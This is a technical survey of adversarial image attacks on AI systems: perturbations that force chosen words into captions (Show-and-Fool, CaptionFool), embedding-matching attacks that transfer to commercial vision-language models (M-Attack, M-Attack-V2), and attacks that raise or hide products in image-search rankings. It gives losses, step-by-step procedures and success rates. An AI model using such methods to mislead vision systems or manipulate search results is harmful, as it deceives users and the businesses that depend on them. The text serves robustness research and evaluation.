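On BLIP-2, the loss that evens out the probabilities lengthened captions to 139.5 tokens when used alone, compared with 119.5 for the loss on the end marker. Combining all three losses produced captions of 226.7 tokens. Even a budget of 2 gave 91.8 tokens, about ten times the length for clean images. The added text was largely invented. The share of objects BLIP mentioned that were not in the photograph rose from 11% to 80%. For MiniGPT-4, the time per image rose from about 10 seconds to 67.

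### Forcing words on a transformer captioner

Show-and-Fool's log-probability loss needs only a decoder that gives each next word a probability, so it can be used with transformers as well as recurrent networks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) extended the subject from purpose-built captioners to large models that serve many tasks. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) later used the log-probability of a chosen phrase to find a universal perturbation for BLIP, a single pattern that forces the same word into the captions of many different images.

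BLIP's encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to let every patch draw on the others. CaptionFool changes only a few of the patches. It first runs a small batch of photographs through the encoder, notes which patches receive the most attention in each, and selects the positions that come up most often. It then looks for one pattern $\delta$ to put there:

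$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x + \delta \odot M),\, w\big)$$

Here $X$ is the batch, $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the selected patches and 0 elsewhere, $f$ is the captioner, and $L$ is the negative log-probability of the target $w$, which always has the form "a picture of a balloon". A second loss with a small weight acts on the encoder's attention. The method comes from Patch-Fool, an attack on image classifiers that computes a new pattern for each image. Parekh instead keeps the pattern and its positions the same for the whole batch. He used 20 photographs from Flickr30k to find each pattern and tested it on 50 COCO images not used in the search.

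With everyday and rare words such as "balloon", "pillow" and "eschew" as targets, changing three patches succeeded on 52% of the test images on average, five on 84% and seven on 94%. Across all the sets of target words Parekh tried, seven patches succeeded on 94–96%. He describes this as changing 7 of 577 patches, or 1.2% of the image. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and vision transformers commonly add one input that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. The number of patches mattered more for some words than for others. With "bulbs" as the target, the attack succeeded on 14% of images with three patches and 90% with seven, while with "bottle" it succeeded on 80% with only three.

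These rates aren't comparable with Show-and-Fool's 95.8% for exact captions. Parekh doesn't define success, but his examples suggest that the target word only has to appear. One example, "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", contains the word "bottle" but not the phrase "a picture of a bottle". The nearest equivalent is Show-and-Fool's 97.1% for a single keyword, but that attack needed a new perturbation for each image.

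Show-and-Fool spreads a faint change over the whole picture, whereas CaptionFool puts strong noise in seven squares. The squares cover little of the image, but a person could easily notice them. Patch-Fool puts no limit on how far the pixels inside a chosen patch may change. CaptionFool's algorithm includes a step that clips the pattern, but Parekh doesn't state the limits. When he scattered the changes over single pixels for a more natural look, he had to alter 25–35% of the pixels to get similar results.

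Parekh says that his harmless target words do not occur in COCO's training captions, which would mean that the attack can force words a captioner has not learned from COCO. This is doubtful for at least one word, "cake", because Show-and-Tell, trained on COCO, described a photograph in Chen and colleagues' experiments as "A cake that is sitting on a table". Rare words are better evidence, and the attack succeeded on 94% of the images with seven patches for both "eschew" and "embonpoint".

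The attack succeeded on 47 of 50 test images, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 84% and 98%. It needs the model's weights, gradients and attention values. Parekh tested it only on BLIP, without an encoder trained to resist perturbations, and leaves open whether the patterns transfer to newer models such as BLIP-2.

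## Changing a caption without access to the decoder

Show-and-Fool and the attacks that followed it computed gradients through the decoder, which an attacker may be unable to do. Developers often take a published network as the encoder and train their own decoder for it, so the attacker may know only the encoder. A commercial service usually discloses neither. But the decoder's only information about the image is the encoder's output. If the encoder represents a photograph of a street the way it represents a photograph of a dog, the decoder will describe a dog, regardless of who trained it.

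### Copying the features of another image

Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that the encoder passes to the decoder for image $x$. An embedding attack chooses a target picture $x_t$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Suppose an encoder outputs three features, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for the clean photograph and (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) for the target picture. The loss starts at 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.14. A perturbation that moves the photograph's features to (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) reduces the loss to 0.02, and the decoder then receives almost the same input as it would for the target picture.

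The loss contains no words, so the attacker doesn't need to know the decoder's vocabulary or design. However, the attacker can't control the wording. They choose a target picture and get whatever caption the decoder writes for it, so they can only get captions that some picture would produce.

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, describe their attack as the first on a captioner through the encoder alone. They train a generator network to produce a perturbation from a fixed pattern of random noise, then scale the perturbation and add it to a photograph. A pretrained image classifier without its last layers computes the features of the perturbed photograph and of a target picture, and training reduces the distance between them. Each generator is trained for one class of photographs and one target picture. Since its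 only input is the fixed noise, it presumably produces the same perturbation for every photograph in the class, which would make this a universal perturbation for that class.

They count an attack as an exact success if the captioner gives the perturbed photograph the same caption as the target picture. They also measure success at three thresholds of METEOR, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that matches words between two captions and accepts synonyms. The table shows the success rates on COCO with the weakest and strongest perturbations.

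| Criterion | Show-and-Tell, weakest | Show-and-Tell, strongest | Show-Attend-and-Tell, weakest | Show-Attend-and-Tell, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR above 0.15 | 71.3% | 90.1% | 74.6% | 95.3% |
| METEOR above 0.20 | 64.1% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 50.4% | 73.5% | 58.6% | 81.5% |
| Same caption | 31.9% | 64.1% | 39.3% | 66.7% |

Attacks that have access to the decoder still succeed much more often. Show-and-Fool forced the exact target caption on Show-and-Tell in 95.8% of cases, with a mean $L_2$ perturbation size of 2.21. The encoder attack succeeded in 31.9% of cases at a size of 1.76 and 64.1% at 6.56. Part of this gap may come from the encoder attack's use of a generator, because Show-and-Fool computed a new perturbation for every image.

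The two captioners are about equally vulnerable to the encoder attack, whereas Xu and colleagues forced over 99% of captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell and fewer than half on Show-and-Tell. This fits their explanation that the gradient weakens as it passes back through Show-and-Tell's decoder, since the encoder attack sends no gradient through the decoder. The slightly higher success rate on Show-Attend-and-Tell means little, because the perturbations that succeeded on it were larger (10.65 against 6.56 for exact captions at the strongest setting). Decoder size also made little difference. Aafaq and colleagues trained two captioners that differed only in hidden-state size (512 and 2,048 numbers), and the weakest perturbations cut CIDEr by about 70% on both.

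### Why a hidden layer is the better target

An ordinary attack on the encoder's classification layer can also change the caption along with the label, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment it usually didn't.

The decoder takes its input from a hidden layer below the class scores, and that layer holds much more information than the label. Suppose the original photograph shows a dog running on grass and the target picture shows a cat asleep on a sofa. An attack on the label is finished as soon as "cat" scores higher than "dog", even if the hidden layer still encodes the grass and the running. An attack on the hidden layer has to reproduce the cat, the sofa and the sleeping together.

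Aafaq and colleagues support this by comparing their own rate for exact captions with the 22.4% and 34.5% that Chen and colleagues reported for attacks on the label. They quote 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but their detailed results give that number for Show-Attend-and-Tell and 64.1% for Show-and-Tell. The comparison also mixes perturbations of different sizes. A fairer comparison uses their weakest perturbations, which produced the exact caption for 31.9% of images. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the label used larger perturbations (2.87 against 1.76) and reached only 22.4%, even though a single related word in the caption counted as a success. The hidden layer therefore does seem to be the better target.

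### A generator that only has to spoil the caption

Matching a target picture requires the right encoder. In *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked for perturbations that would also work on captioners with other encoders, and settled for an untargeted attack. Their generator takes a photograph and produces a perturbation for it in one pass, changing no pixel by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. They trained it on 6,000 photographs from Flickr8k with a complete Show-Attend-and-Tell model as the surrogate, so the attacker needs a decoder, but it doesn't have to be the target's.

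The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \cos(F, F') + 1.5\,L_{\mathrm{match}} - 2\,\mathrm{CE}$$

$F$ and $F'$ are the encoder's features for the clean and the perturbed photograph, so the first part pushes the two apart. CE is the cross-entropy of the correct caption, and subtracting it makes that caption unlikely. The middle part uses two additional networks, trained beforehand to place image regions and words in a shared space. For each word $i$ of the correct caption, with vector $b_i$, it forms a weighted average $d_i$ of the image regions that fit the word best, and computes

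$$L_{\mathrm{local}} = \log \sum_i \exp\big(\cos(d_i, b_i)\big)$$

The last term in $L_{\mathrm{match}}$ is similar but uses the whole image and the whole caption. If the correct caption is "a dog runs on the beach", lowering this loss makes the image region with the dog match the word "dog" less well.

Wu and colleagues measured the damage as a fall in the usual caption scores. The CIDEr scores for several captioners were:

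| Captioner | Trained on | Clean | Attacked | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell (the surrogate) | Flickr8k | 0.559 | 0.256 | 54% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Flickr30k | 0.472 | 0.224 | 53% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | COCO | 1.021 | 0.535 | 48% |
| Top-down attention | COCO | 1.172 | 0.735 | 37% |
| Transformer | COCO | 1.232 | 0.708 | 43% |

The attack weakened little against captioners trained on different data, but more against the five with different architectures, where CIDEr fell by 33–43%. On the top-down model, random noise of the same strength lowered CIDEr only from 1.172 to 1.155, while Show-and-Fool's perturbations, transferred from the surrogate, lowered it to 0.887. FGSM lowered it to 0.878, but its iterative version only to 0.942. Wu and colleagues explain that optimising one image for many steps overfits the perturbation to the surrogate.

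They also trained generators with one loss each and tested them on the Flickr30k model, which had a clean CIDEr score of 0.472. The loss on the encoder's features reduced the score to 0.350, the matching loss to 0.273 and the cross-entropy to 0.268, compared with 0.224 for all three together. The encoder-only loss was the weakest, so training the generator against some decoder helps even when the target's decoder is unseen.

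Wu and colleagues' attacks produced mostly fluent captions, whereas Xu and colleagues' untargeted attacks had produced ungrammatical strings of words. Forty people judged six of Wu and colleagues' captions and rated them grammatical and clear in 220 of 240 answers. Wu and colleagues also tried one image on a commercial captioning service from Tencent, which changed its description from a puppy on grass to a man on a path in the woods, but they report no success rate for the service.

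### Searching with queries alone

An attacker without a suitable surrogate model can still submit images and read the captions. In *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), the attacker changes a few hundred pixels and uses the returned captions to decide which changes to keep.

The method first chooses which pixels to search. A separate captioner with an attention mechanism, such as Show-Attend-and-Tell, gives each pixel a weight for every word it writes. The method adds up each pixel's weights over the caption to find the parts of the image that mattered most overall, and keeps the half of the pixels with the highest totals.

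It then uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colour changes, and each colour value can change by up to 50. To make a new candidate, the method takes three old ones and adds half the difference between the second and the third to the first. If the three old candidates change a pixel's red value by 20, 40 and 10, the new one changes it by 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 35. The attacker submits the resulting image and keeps the candidate if the caption's BLEU score against the reference has dropped. Performance levelled off after about five generations, so a population of 50 would need around 250 queries per image.

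On COCO, changing 500 pixels chosen by attention lowered Show-Attend-and-Tell's BLEU score for one- and two-word sequences by 0.188, from 0.504. For BLIP, changing 1,000 pixels lowered it by 0.104, from 0.489. With randomly chosen pixels, the scores fell by 0.179 and 0.073. For BLIP, the other two BLEU variants showed no clear gap between attention and random selection (for single words, the falls were 0.060 and 0.059). Most of the damage therefore comes from the search, and the attention map adds little.

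Li, Ni and colleagues also report that their attack does more damage than Show-and-Fool, FGSM and PGD, which use the model's gradients. This doesn't show that queries are better than gradients, because their attack could change each pixel value by up to 50, while FGSM was limited to 8. Show-and-Fool was also designed to produce a chosen caption with the smallest possible change to the image, rather than to lower BLEU.

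### Several surrogate encoders and random crops

Commercial multimodal models can describe images and answer questions about them, but their developers keep the encoder secret. The embedding attack therefore depends on transfer. The attacker alters an image so that its features match the target picture's on encoders he can download, and hopes that they will also match on the hidden encoder.

AttackVLM, published by Yunqing Zhao, Pang and colleagues in 2023, was the first targeted attack of this kind on large vision-language models. It used CLIP and BLIP as surrogates, and matching the features of a target picture worked better than matching those of a target sentence. The attack worked on open models, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that it succeeded on at most 2% of images with the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini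 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found that the perturbations in failed attacks by AttackVLM and two later methods resembled uniform noise without recognisable detail. The models often described these images as "blurry" or "abstract".

Their own method, M-Attack, repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random rectangle covering between half and all of the perturbed image, and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
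2. Run both crops through three CLIP encoders and compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in each.
3. Average the three similarities and compute the gradient for the pixels inside the crop.
4. Move each of those pixels one small step in the direction that raises the average, and clip the total change to a budget of 16.

With $f_1, \dots, f_m$ for the surrogate encoders and $T_s$ and $T_t$ for the two random crops, each round raises

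$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\Big(f_j\big(T_s(x+\delta)\big),\, f_j\big(T_t(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

Two crops that each cover more than half of the image always overlap, so successive rounds keep changing shared areas, especially near the centre, while each also adds something new. Without cropping, the perturbed image came closest to the target picture on the surrogates but transferred worst, probably because it was fitted to the way those encoders process one fixed arrangement of pixels. Cropping shifts and enlarges the picture, so the target's features have to be recognisable in several positions and sizes. Cropping the perturbed image was essential, but cropping the target picture made little difference.

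The ensemble of surrogates has a similar purpose, because a pattern that three encoders recognise is more likely to transfer to a fourth. The three encoders divide the image into patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. The smaller patches gave perturbations with finer detail, and the larger ones preserved the overall structure. Using a single encoder instead reduced the success rates by about 40%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested 100 pairs of images in early 2025. They had people write several keywords for each target image and counted how many appeared in the attacked model's description. They also asked a language model to rate how similar that description was to the attacked model's description of the target image, and counted any rating above 0.3 as a success.

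| Model | Language-model judge | At least one keyword | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

Models trained to reason before they answer, such as o1, were no harder to fool. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text and probably share their vision components with the ordinary versions.

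### Newer attacks and the models of 2026

Several groups have since modified M-Attack. FOA-Attack, by Jia, Gao and colleagues, matches the embeddings of individual patches as well as the vector for the whole image. MPCAttack, from 2026, adds two surrogates of other kinds: DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a second version of M-Attack by its original developers.

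M-Attack-V2 addresses a flaw in how M-Attack crops images. Even when the crops from successive rounds overlapped, the cosine similarity between their gradients was almost zero, so the rounds pushed the shared pixels in nearly unrelated directions instead of reinforcing one another. This happens because vision transformers divide an image along a fixed grid. A slight shift in the crop changes what falls into each patch, and attention spreads the difference through the whole network.

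The main remedy is to average the gradients of ten crops in every round. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific parts of different gradients have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.05, this is 0.145$\sigma^2$, about a seventh of the variance for one crop. M-Attack-V2 also stops cropping the target picture heavily, because heavy crops keep changing the goal. It matches a mildly altered version of the target and, with less weight, two similar pictures from COCO. It also uses momentum to carry over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, and it now uses four CLIP encoders. Together these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2.

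Zhao and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026 and have since added newer models. The table gives success rates, as scored by the language-model judge, for 100 image pairs with a budget of 16. The last two columns show results for attacks that also use DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B as surrogates.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2, more surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
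| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 44% | 60% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 45% | 61% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 22% | 76% | 49% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 87% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 99% |

AttackVLM stayed at or below 5% on all six. SGHA-Attack, another method from 2026, did too, but this may not have been a fair test. Some of its images are not public, so Zhao and colleagues had to use a fallback setting.

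These rates are imprecise. With 100 pairs, a true rate of 60% can easily be measured as anything from 50% to 70%, and the models' answers vary between requests. Figures for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Astra range from 60% to 69% across the paper's experiments. On 1,000 pairs, the rate was 53%, compared with 36% for FOA-Attack and 28% for M-Attack. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the individual numbers, although it comes from the developers of the winning method.

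Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The low figures for the older Claude models may reflect a poor choice of surrogates rather than a robust encoder. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 with only two surrogates at a time. Against Claude 3.7, a pair with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images, and a pair with 14-pixel patches on 6%. Against GPT-4o, the same pairs succeeded on 79% and 94%.

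The reasoning model o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image, described the target picture in 98% of cases. In some of these, it flagged an area as suspicious and inspected it, but its final answer still described the target.

A budget of 16 is fairly large. In a small study, people who knew some images were perturbed picked out 42% of them at this budget and 27% at a budget of 8. At a budget of 8, the success rates on the three GPT-6 models fell to between 44% and 51%, and at 4 they were at most 20%. Grok 4.7 still failed on 57% of images at the smallest budget.

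Simple input processing protected older models unevenly. JPEG compression left M-Attack-V2 with 97% on GPT-4o. Purification, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, reduced this to 72% in a mild form and 7% in a strong one. The strong form nearly generates a new image, so it could also remove details that users need.

### Counting successes in free text

Except for exact matches, all these success rates depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as a match. An example from Aafaq and colleagues shows how much this matters. The target caption is "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", and their attack on various photographs produced the four captions below. The last column assumes that the keywords are "dog", "sitting" and "bottle".

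| Caption | METEOR | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen | above 0.25 | 2 of 3 |
| a dog looks around while sitting in a room | 0.20 to 0.25 | 2 of 3 |
| a dog that is laying down on ground | 0.15 to 0.20 | 1 of 3 |
| a dog looking around with open mouth | below 0.15 | 1 of 3 |

The success rate for these four is 0% by exact match, 25% with a METEOR threshold of 0.25 and 75% with a threshold of 0.15. It is 100% if one keyword is enough, 50% if half of them must appear, and 0% if all must. The right criterion depends on the attacker's goal. All four attacks succeed for an attacker who wants a street scene described as a dog, but fail for one who needs the caption to mention the bottle.

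The same thing happens on a larger scale in M-Attack's results. On GPT-4o, the judge counts 95% of the attacks as successes, but only 13% of the descriptions contain every keyword. The "over 90%" in the paper's title therefore refers to descriptions that resemble the target picture in some respects. These descriptions usually include the main subject but leave out some of the action or setting.

Other researchers can check keyword matching because the keywords are fixed in advance. But whether "child" counts as "kid" still depends on a language model, and Li, Zhao and colleagues checked only a fifth of its decisions by hand. The loosest keyword threshold also counts some coincidental matches. AttackVLM scores at most 2% on GPT-6 Astra according to the judge but 13–14% at this threshold, presumably because words such as "man" or "standing" fit many photographs. The choice of keywords matters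 less. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write a second set for 100 target pictures, the result stayed the same for 87–93% of images, depending on the threshold.

The language-model judge can recognise a paraphrase that shares no keyword with the target, but its threshold of 0.3 is arbitrary, and a new judge may be stricter or more lenient. GPT-4o judged the 2025 results and GPT-6.1 Sol those for the newest models, so part of the difference between the two generations could come from the judge. Which attack is better can also depend on the criterion. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 with the additional surrogates beats MPCAttack according to the judge (99% to 98%), but produces all the keywords less often (45% to 51%).

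Neither criterion requires the caption to omit the original content. The caption "a bicycle with a faint picture of a child eating cake over it" could satisfy both, even though it would describe the perturbed image quite accurately.

Untargeted attacks have no target caption to compare with, and Wu and colleagues and Li, Ni and colleagues report only the average fall in caption scores. AICAttack lowered the average score on Show-Attend-and-Tell from 0.504 to 0.316. This could mean that about 37% of the captions became useless and the rest stayed the same, or that every caption became somewhat less like its references, in some cases through harmless paraphrase. To distinguish these cases, people or a judge must check whether each caption is still true of the photograph. Wu and colleagues did this with 70 people for a single image, and 69 of them preferred the correct caption to the adversarial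 one.

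## Moving images up or down a search ranking

In search by image, a user submits a photograph, and the system returns the gallery images whose embeddings lie closest to it. An online shop can use this to find products that look like the one in a customer's picture. An attacker may want a product to appear nearer the top of the list, or want a competitor's product to drop out of sight. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, separate these goals and also distinguish which image the attacker can change:

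| | Raise a product | Lower a product |
|---|---|---|
| Change the candidate | A seller perturbs the picture of his own product | A seller perturbs the picture of a competitor's product |
| Change the query | Someone who intercepts the customer's picture promotes a product | Someone who intercepts the customer's picture hides a product |

### A loss in place of the rank

Write $d(q,c)$ for the distance between the embeddings of query $q$ and candidate $c$, and $X$ for the gallery. The rank of $c$ is one more than the number of candidates that lie closer to the query:

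$$\mathrm{Rank}(q,c) = 1 + \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[d(q,x) < d(q,c)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. A small change to the image usually shifts the distances without reversing any comparison, so the rank stays the same and its gradient is zero. Where a comparison does reverse, the rank jumps and has no derivative. PGD therefore can't optimize the rank directly.

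Zhou and colleagues replace each comparison with the distance by which the candidate loses it. To raise $c$ for a set of queries $Q$, they use PGD to minimise

$$L(\delta) = \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X} \max\big(0,\; d(q, c+\delta) - d(q,x)\big)$$

Each term is a triplet loss with no margin. Swapping the two distances gives the loss for moving $c$ down the ranking. A query attack perturbs $q$ instead, and the first sum runs over the candidates to be moved.

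Suppose the attacker's candidate lies at distance 0.70 from the query, behind four others at 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. The loss is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.05. If a step moves the candidate to 0.65, it stays in fifth place, but the loss drops to 0.85. At 0.58, it moves up to fourth place, and the loss is 0.59.

When there is only one query and the attacker perturbs the candidate, all the non-zero terms have the same gradient, so the attack pulls the candidate's embedding towards the query's. With several queries, the attack weights each query's pull by the number of rivals still ranked above the candidate, so the queries that rank the candidate lowest have the most influence. If the attacker perturbs the query instead, each non-zero term also pushes the query's embedding away from a rival's.

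### When several queries pull in different directions

Raising one candidate for several queries at once may be impossible in some cases, but it is possible in others. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding space has query $q_1$ at (0, 0) and $q_2$ at (4, 0). Besides the attacker's candidate, the gallery contains A at (−3, 0), which is 3 away from $q_1$, and B at (7, 0), which is 3 away from $q_2$. A perturbation that moves the candidate to (2, 0) puts it 2 away from both queries, so it ranks first for both.

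Now place $q_2$ at (8, 0) and B at (11, 0). The nearest rival is still 3 away from each query, but no point lies within 3 of both queries when they are 8 apart. The attacker has to compromise:

| Candidate's position | Distance to $q_1$ | Distance to $q_2$ | Rank for $q_1$ | Rank for $q_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

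The candidate ranks better at (2, 0), where it comes first for one query and ranks no lower for the other. But the loss is lower at (4, 0), because it adds up distances instead of rank positions. The loss and the rank always agree for a single query, but they can disagree when the goals for different queries conflict.

By the triangle inequality, the candidate can come first for both queries only if the distances from each query to its nearest rival add up to more than the distance between the queries. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), who extended the earlier study in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, suspect that such geometric limits are one of the main reasons why attacks weaken as the number of queries grows. (Some items do lie close to very many queries, which a later section covers.)

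### How far the images move

In the 2020 experiments, rank is a percentage of the gallery, where 0% is the top and 100% the bottom. The table shows average ranks on Stanford Online Products, a collection of 120,000 product photographs from eBay, with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale). The columns on the right give the number of queries for which the attacker moves one candidate, or the number of candidates the attacker moves for one query.

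| Attack | Before | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise by changing the candidate | 50 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Lower by changing the candidate | 1.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Raise by changing the query | 50 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 16.3 | 25.8 |
| Lower by changing the query | 0.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 |

Lowering a candidate's rank for ten queries is almost as easy as lowering it for one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the queries. To test lowering, they took queries from the 1% of images closest to the candidate, so moving the candidate away from one query usually moves it away from all of them. To test raising, they drew queries at random, and these are often far apart.

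These percentages can overstate the attacker's success. In a gallery of 60,000 images, roughly the size of this test set, a rank of 2.6% is about place 1,560, which no shopper would reach. Only the first entry in the table, which rounds to 0.0%, puts the candidate within about 30 places of the top. However, these candidates started in the middle of the list, while a real seller would probably want to promote a product for searches in which it already ranks fairly high. Lowering a candidate requires a much smaller change in rank, because a product that drops from 1.9% to 10% is already as hidden from shoppers as one at 99%.

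On handwritten digits (MNIST), the same attacks needed a far larger budget. Raising a candidate for one query moved it from 50% to 44.6% with a budget of 0.01, to 12.7% with 0.1 and to 2.1% with 0.3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that input size is one reason, since a digit has 784 pixel values and a product photograph has 150,528, so many more small changes can add up in the photograph. Input size can't be the whole explanation, because Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits, yet a budget of 0.1 lowered candidates there to 87.2%, compared with 15.4% on MNIST. The researchers also suggest that models trained on harder data are easier to attack, which fits this result better.

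The trained model matters too. In the extended study, a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale lowered product photographs only to 55.7%. The model was again a ResNet-18 and ranked the right product first about as often as the earlier one (for 62.9% of queries, compared with 63.1%). The slightly smaller budget may explain part of the difference. The later study also scaled all embeddings to length 1.

### Keeping the query's other results in place

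A perturbed query can give the attack away. If a customer searches with a picture of a lamp and gets shelves and toasters, something is obviously wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second loss to their query attacks. It takes the five most relevant candidates that the attacker doesn't want to move, $C_{\mathrm{keep}}$, and applies the loss for raising candidates to them:

$$L_{\mathrm{attack}}(q+\delta,\, C) + \xi\, L_{\mathrm{raise}}(q+\delta,\, C_{\mathrm{keep}})$$

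The constant $\xi$ sets how much these five count. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, moving a single candidate gave these average ranks, in per cent:

| $\xi$ | Raised candidate (from 50) | Results to keep | Lowered candidate (from 0.5) | Results to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

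Without the second loss, query attacks are about as strong as candidate attacks, so the weaker query results in the previous table are largely due to this loss, which is meant to keep the attack unnoticed. The loss weakens attacks that lower a candidate's rank more than attacks that raise it, because a candidate near the top usually lies close to the other top results, and the query can't easily move away from one of them while staying near the rest.

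In the extended study, $\xi$ grows exponentially as the five results slip down the list. As a result, a larger budget can make the attack less effective. On photographs of cars, a budget of 2 moved a candidate down the ranking from 0.5% to 10.0%, but a budget of 8 moved it only to 3.8%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the larger steps quickly displace the results that should stay, and the optimiser then uses later steps to bring them back.

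### Searching with a disguised image

A query attack can also aim at a complete list of results. The targeted mismatch attack of Tolias and colleagues starts from a harmless picture, the carrier, and perturbs it until its embedding matches that of a hidden target. In their example, the uploaded picture looks like a flower, but the system returns photographs of a tower. With $x_c$ for the carrier and $x_t$ for the target, they minimise

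$$\ell(x, x_t) + \lambda \|x - x_c\|^2$$

If the attacker knows the whole system, $\ell$ can be 1 minus the inner product of the two embeddings. The embedding attacks on captioners in the previous section came later and use much the same idea. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss doesn't penalise distance from the carrier, so the target itself would be a perfect solution, but the optimisation starts at the carrier and finds a match close by. On one test set, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 made the distortion about 22 times smaller but lowered the average similarity to the target's embedding from 0.990 to 0.767.

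The attacker may not know how the system pools its features. The network produces a grid of values for each feature, and pooling turns each grid into one number, such as its maximum or average. A perturbation fitted to one kind of pooling may not work with another. Tolias and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest averages the loss over several kinds of pooling. Another matches the whole grid, which guarantees the same result under any pooling. The third matches only a histogram of each grid's values, regardless of their positions. For example, the grids (0, 0, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 0, 0) have the same histogram, and so the same maximum (5) and average (1.5).

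The table shows the change in mean average precision, in percentage points, when the disguised image replaced the target as the query. The attacker wants the disguised image to retrieve the same results as the target, so a change of zero is ideal. GeM pooling takes a generalised mean, which lies between the average and the maximum.

| Pooling in the system | mAP with the target | Fitted to GeM only | Several poolings | Histogram | Whole grid |
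|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeM | 41.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Maximum | 37.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 32.9 | −4.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Matching the whole grid also fixes where each feature occurs, so outlines of the target can show up in the disguised image, and the researchers could reconstruct the target's content from the network's internal values. Using the histogram avoids both problems.

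A search system is harder to attack when its image resolution is unknown. Search systems shrink images before processing them, and the perturbation consists mostly of differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose it changes four adjacent pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8. A system that averages pairs of pixels cancels it, while one that keeps every second pixel turns it into a uniform +8. Even two implementations of the same shrinking method gave different embeddings. Tolias and colleagues therefore optimise for several sizes together, and at each step they blur the image before shrinking it. The blur removes the finest patterns, so only coarser ones, which survive resampling better, can reduce the loss.

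With the histogram loss and a ResNet-18, the changes in mAP on photographs of Paris landmarks were:

| Image size in the system | mAP with the target | Without blurring | With blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pixels | 46.9 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 768 pixels | 48.0 | −7.2 | −6.0 |
| 512 pixels | 49.7 | −20.7 | −11.9 |

Blurring nearly halves the loss at 512 pixels, but the disguised query still performs clearly worse than the target.

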